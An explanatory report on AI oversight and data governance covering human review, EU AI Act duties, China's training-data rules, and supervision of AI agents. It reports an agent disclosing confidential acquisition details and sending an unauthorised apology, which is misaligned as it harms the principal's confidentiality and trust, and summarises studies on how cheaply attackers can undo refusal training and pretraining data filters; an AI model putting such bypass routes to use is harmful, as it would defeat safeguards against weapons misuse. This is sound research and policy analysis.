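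A supporter of data governance could reply that schools should record caring duties. That would work well for common circumstances but less well for rare combinations or unforeseen events, and some families will reasonably not want such facts in a database. A greater problem for human discretion is that it also allows prejudice, since the teacher may talk to one failing student and dismiss another as lazy.

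Overseers may also use their discretion less than the argument assumes. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations in simulated cases. If a person is involved mainly to handle exceptions, they should perhaps decide without a score, as Green recommends when discretion is essential and the algorithm is unreliable.

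### Who takes the blame

Software can't compensate a victim or be deterred by punishment, so somebody has to answer for its decisions. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi consider this one of the main reasons for human oversight, which identifies people or organisations that can be held responsible.

Human operators may be blamed for failures over which they had little control. TechDispatch quotes Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

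Green applies a similar analysis to Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the companies and the department's leaders more responsible because they had introduced a system known to perform poorly on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

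How much blame an overseer deserves depends on what that person could realistically have noticed and changed. A loan officer who has 18 seconds per file and sees only a score is a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone than the detective, who can look for other evidence before an arrest.

The need for a responsible party doesn't in itself justify an overseer for each decision. The law can hold the company liable, or the manager who approved the system. Under Green's proposal, agency leaders would put their reasons for using the algorithm in writing, which would make it harder to shift the blame to staff later. Green would still hold staff partly accountable for tasks they could reasonably be expected to perform.

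Organisations can also use the mere presence of a person to reassure the public. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people raised concerns, the service called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

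Wilson and colleagues particularly object to the phrase "human in the loop". It comes from control engineering, where a sensor sends readings to a controller, which directs a machine, and the sensor then measures the result. They argue that decision systems usually have no such loop, though the phrase fits training in which people repeatedly correct a model. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

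That question is more useful than the objection to the metaphor, because a lender could drop the word "loop", advertise that "an officer reviews every refusal" and mislead its customers just as badly. Wilson and colleagues have not yet measured how common humanwashing is, but they plan to run surveys and observe people at work.

### Oversight as a means to fairness

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi make the best case for oversight as a means to fairness, which for them includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. A provider can't foresee every setting in which customers will use its system, and the system may change after it is sold. For example, a credit model tested on national data may keep refusing applicants in a fishing town who earn their income in three months of the year. Someone on the spot, such as a loan officer, has to notice this, and needs the authority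 to act and enough sympathy to ask why an applicant's file looks odd.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi acknowledge that overseers often perform badly, but blame much of this on conditions that organisations and lawmakers can change. The AI Act does not expressly guarantee overseers enough time. It makes providers responsible for identifying oversight measures, although deployers know more about the setting. It also does not require the two to cooperate before the system is first used. A provider may design the screen so that overseers see the system's recommendation before they can form their own view. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi want early cooperation, adjustable screens, and clear instructions on when overseers should intervene and how long they should take.

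The field evidence gives this case some support. Allegheny's hotline staff and the social workers in the randomised trial had information that the algorithm lacked, unlike the professionals who failed to correct a discriminatory AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Defenders can therefore argue that many experiments tested a poor form of oversight and that the law should require a better one. Better oversight would be expensive, and lenders would probably reserve it for a small share of their files.

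Even well-supported overseers may miss discrimination that appears only across many cases, as the doctors who used the hospital software mostly did. Empathy with the patients they saw would not have helped those the software never selected. To prevent discrimination, somebody also has to compare outcomes between groups, a task Gaube and colleagues assign to their systemic layer.

Green also objects that if overseers corrected every mistake in a system of mass surveillance, it would be harder to argue against the surveillance itself. Defenders of oversight can accept this as a reason to decide whether a system should exist before assigning anyone to watch it. But people subject to a system that is already running still need someone who can stop a bad decision.

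## General-purpose models and AI agents

A credit model performs one task, so a lender can check whether its data suit that task. The models behind chatbots learn from much of the internet and can write letters, fix software and answer medical questions. AI agents use these models to take many steps toward a goal on their own, such as sending emails, buying goods or changing files. Lawmakers designed the data governance and human oversight duties for systems with a fixed dataset and a decision that a person can review, and the newer systems often have neither.

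### Representative of what?

There is no particular set of cases that a general-purpose model's training data should resemble. A clinic in Lisbon that uses the model to summarise patients' notes needs it to be trained on a lot of medical Portuguese, while a software company in Texas needs almost none, so no share of Portuguese in the data is right for both.

A developer who matches the data to what people ask the model will partly be matching it to what the model already does well. If the model writes poor Swahili, Swahili speakers will give up on it, and the usage records will understate the need for Swahili. Lenders have the same problem, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

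The AI Act's data governance rules, in Article 10, don't cover general-purpose models themselves, because they apply only to high-risk systems, which have an intended purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content. Article 10 does apply when a company builds a credit scoring tool on such a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the company's duties depend on what counts as "training data". The term could cover only the data the company used to adapt the model, or it could also include the data the model's developer used.

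Under the narrow reading, most of what shaped the model goes unexamined, while a company is responsible under the broad one for data it has never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues think the broad reading is possible for personal data, and that the developer would then have to pass on information about where those data came from. Under either reading, the company can still test the tool on its own loan applications, where "representative" has a clear meaning.

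### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also decide what a general-purpose model should not learn, which is easier than deciding what it should learn when it has no fixed purpose. Few legitimate users need a chatbot that can explain how to make a biological weapon. Most developers leave such information in the training data and then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training works poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a little further training can undo it.

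O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering training data can prevent a model from learning harmful material in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version of the final stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

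The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately, but somewhat better when they could compare the options. The effect of filtering lasted through further training on up to about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles weakened those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

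Removing whole documents from training data is crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

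Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in specialised models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

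### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering makes misuse harder only if restoring the knowledge costs more than an attacker can pay. In the protein models, doing so cost at most about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in "Deep Ignorance" would cost under $100 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore deters people who lack the data or expertise but offers little protection against a well-informed laboratory.

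Developers may be able to raise the cost. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents but used some of them for occasional steps in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it matched an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
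|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, with little harm to its general abilities. But the 2.09 million tokens needed to retrain it are only about 0.01% of the text it was trained on. The figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", partly because the tests differ. Predicting medical text as well as before is easier than answering difficult exam questions.

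Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and trained the models further. They argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the passage could read it themselves. This argument is weaker if the model can explain a technical paper that the person would not understand, or if an agent searches for the paper by itself.

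A related technique confines unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that developers can later delete, so they can give trusted users the full model and everyone else the version without that knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports tests that used harmless substitutes, such as knowledge of Spanish, and predicts that the technique will have the same weakness, in that the model could still use the deleted information if someone supplied it.

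Filtering also seems better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, but a model can learn rudeness from almost any kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise such material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that filtering has produced durable safeguards for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for toxicity or narrow scientific topics.

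Image models show a limit of data governance. In the experiments in *No Safe Dose* (2026), models produced unsafe pictures even when the training set contained none that the safety filter had flagged. In a version trained on real images, 23.1% of the outputs were unsafe. Later training on only safe pictures raised the rate for every model, possibly because it made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic. An inspector could therefore have correctly certified the dataset as clean even though the model trained on it produced unsafe pictures.

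Nobody knows how well these results carry over to the leading models, which are much larger and may infer missing facts from the remaining data. Developers who filter their data seldom publish enough for outsiders to evaluate the filtering. "Open Technical Problems" reports that model cards often omit how much data a company removed.

### China's rules on training data

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a filter can suppress any information its owner does not want. China's regulation of generative AI includes such filtering, along with rules on quality, copyright and privacy, and is the most developed example of a regime that puts data governance first.

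China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take effective steps to make their data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must also write clear rules for labelling data, train the people who do it and spot-check the results. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask any provider to explain the sources and labelling of its training data.

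The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. A provider must sample each source before collecting data from it, and may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must sample again after collection, with the same limit, and then filter all the remaining data. The person who labels an item must not also review it, and at least one reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer.

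These rules are far more specific than Article 10, and an inspector can check many of them. But the 5% limit applies only to forbidden content, which in China includes incitement to subvert the state, obscenity and ethnic hatred. The lender's false defaults would pass because the limit does not cover inaccurate data. The labelling rules are more relevant because they require accuracy and a second reader. That reader would catch a clerk's slips, but perhaps not an unfair rule that the whole branch followed.

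The Chinese standard also combines data rules with tests of a model's outputs. At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, and the service must refuse obviously extreme questions. The output test is a sensible precaution because the standard accepts a source with 4% forbidden content, and some of that content will get through the filter. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. The regime shows that a government can write detailed rules for training data at this scale, but it is not yet evidence that such rules reduce harm.

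### Data instead of computing power as a trigger

Regulators also have to decide which general-purpose models deserve close attention. The EU, California and New York base this decision largely on the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act as adopted presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a huge one in a research laboratory. They would judge risk by how a model will be used and whether its training data suit that use. For instance, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may fail in a rural African clinic, however much computing power was used to train it. Developers would disclose the subjects their data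 cover, the data's origin and age, and measures of bias. An industry body or a government institute would then rate the model for particular uses, and the rating could expire as the data aged.

The protein models support part of this argument. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, yet Maiwald and colleagues consider such models a substantial risk because they could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A rule based on computing power would miss these models, but one that applied to any model trained on certain viral sequences would cover them.

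Such a rule works for a short list of dangerous data. Suitability for use is much harder to turn into a trigger because, as with "representative", a general-purpose model has no single use to compare the data with. A developer can also estimate computing power as a single number before training begins, whereas somebody has to search the data. The search is feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered their entire dataset in about a day and a half on 80 powerful chips. Frazier and Reddie themselves would keep computing power as a secondary trigger for a closer look at a model's data, which seems the more practical way to use both.

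### Data that agents collect as they work

With an agent, the training data is a smaller part of the problem. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with an agent that investigates applicants. The agent searches the web, finds a newspaper report about a fraudster with the same name as an applicant, and saves a note. The next time the applicant asks for a loan, the agent reads the note and refuses. This can happen even when the training data is excellent, and nobody could have found the error by inspecting datasets beforehand.

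Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 10 presumes a finite dataset, collected for a known purpose and settled before the system goes on sale. Agents keep taking in new data, often for purposes nobody specified in advance. The Act requires providers to manage risks continuously, but its data rules apply mostly before launch. Article 4a's deletion condition has a similar weakness, because a company would have to keep repeating its bias test on an agent that changes its methods from task to task.

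Agents can also misuse accurate data. In 2025 a start-up's agent disclosed confidential details of a possible company acquisition to an outsider and then sent an apology that nobody had authorised. The agent had found the details while working, not in its training data. Similarly, an assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history but should not disclose their bank balance.

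The argument is strongest for agents that learn from experience or keep a memory. Many agents run on a model that no longer changes, and for these the original training data still matter, even if they are no longer enough. The Act also covers some later data, because a deployer of a high-risk system must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Gardhouse and colleagues think this suggests a single check at launch, but accept that a regulator could read it as a continuing duty. These rules will not apply to many agents, because an agent is high-risk only if its intended use is on the Act's list or it forms part of certain regulated products.

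Data governance can apply to an agent while it works, but it then has to cover more than datasets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes rules for the information a system retrieves, infers, remembers or acts on, as well as the information its makers collected. The lender could restrict its agent to official registers, make it record the source of every note and delete notes after a month. It could also forbid the agent to refuse anyone on the basis of a web search, though this would be more a limit on action than a rule about data.

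### Too many actions to approve

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why the obvious way to supervise an agent, making it ask permission, fails. Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a research group's leader, answering, declining or forwarding dozens of messages an hour. If it deals with 40 and the leader spends a minute checking each, she loses 40 minutes of every hour and might as well write the replies herself. At three seconds each, she is approving messages she has hardly read.

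Approval rates are weak evidence of which of these is happening. A user who approves 97 of an agent's 100 requests may have a very good agent, or may have stopped reading the requests, which is a familiar form of automation bias. As with loan officers, an employer could find out by slipping in a few requests that the user should refuse.

Even a careful user may approve a series of actions that do harm only in combination. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. Improved models did better in Anthropic's offices, with a second agent acting as chief executive, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost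 more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Some of the discounts might have looked reasonable to someone who saw only one at a time.

Reviewing the totals once a week would reveal the losses only after they had occurred. A stop button has a similar drawback, since someone or something must recognise when to press it. Gardhouse and colleagues add that undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an email has been sent or a payment completed. They think Article 14 wrongly assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse it. This is difficult when agents work much faster and on a much larger scale than any person, and even more difficult when several agents interact.

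### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues would therefore move much of the supervision to before the agent acts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, made up of rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has acted, the person inspects the records, including the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda. The group leader might let the agent arrange meetings and decline routine invitations, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and require it to pass on every message from a journalist.

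People still intervene while the agent is working, but only in cases that meet the conditions set in the agenda. If 5% of the leader's 40 messages an hour meet one of her conditions, she has two to read and can spend several minutes on each.

Managers have long supervised employees this way, by agreeing on goals and checking results. But employees also learn a lot that nobody writes down, and can say when an instruction makes no sense. Baum and colleagues warn that people can't count on an AI agent to do this, so they have to spell out commitments that a colleague would take for granted.

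The limits can be badly chosen. Suppose the lender lets its agent grant loans of up to €2,000 without asking. A gang could obtain €570,000 by submitting 300 applications for €1,900 each, without breaking the limit. A daily ceiling of €50,000 on all such loans would stop the agent after 26 of them, but the lender will set this ceiling only if it has thought of the fraud, or of large losses in general. Advance limits, like stop buttons, therefore depend on foresight, although a ceiling on the total damage requires less of it than a list of everything that could go wrong.

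Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which their scheme can fail. The person may write a poor agenda, the system may translate it badly into working constraints, the agent may not comply, or the inspection afterwards may miss what happened. Separating these failures helps to establish who is responsible. If the agent ignored a clear ceiling, the lender should look first at the software, but if nobody set a ceiling, the lender's managers are at fault.

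Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who set the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They mean a moral duty to explain and respond, not legal liability. This duty could still make a junior employee another moral crumple zone if an employer hands them an agent whose limits they can't change. The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it might create an illusion of control. They report no experiment that compares setting limits in advance with approving each action.

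Gardhouse and colleagues argue that limits set in advance are compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. It is largely up to the deployer to put these limits into practice, since a lender, for example, knows how much it can afford to lose in a day. But the researchers doubt that the deployer's general duty to follow the provider's instructions would oblige it to set up such complex arrangements. If a software company recommended a daily limit, it would therefore be unclear whether the lender had to set one.
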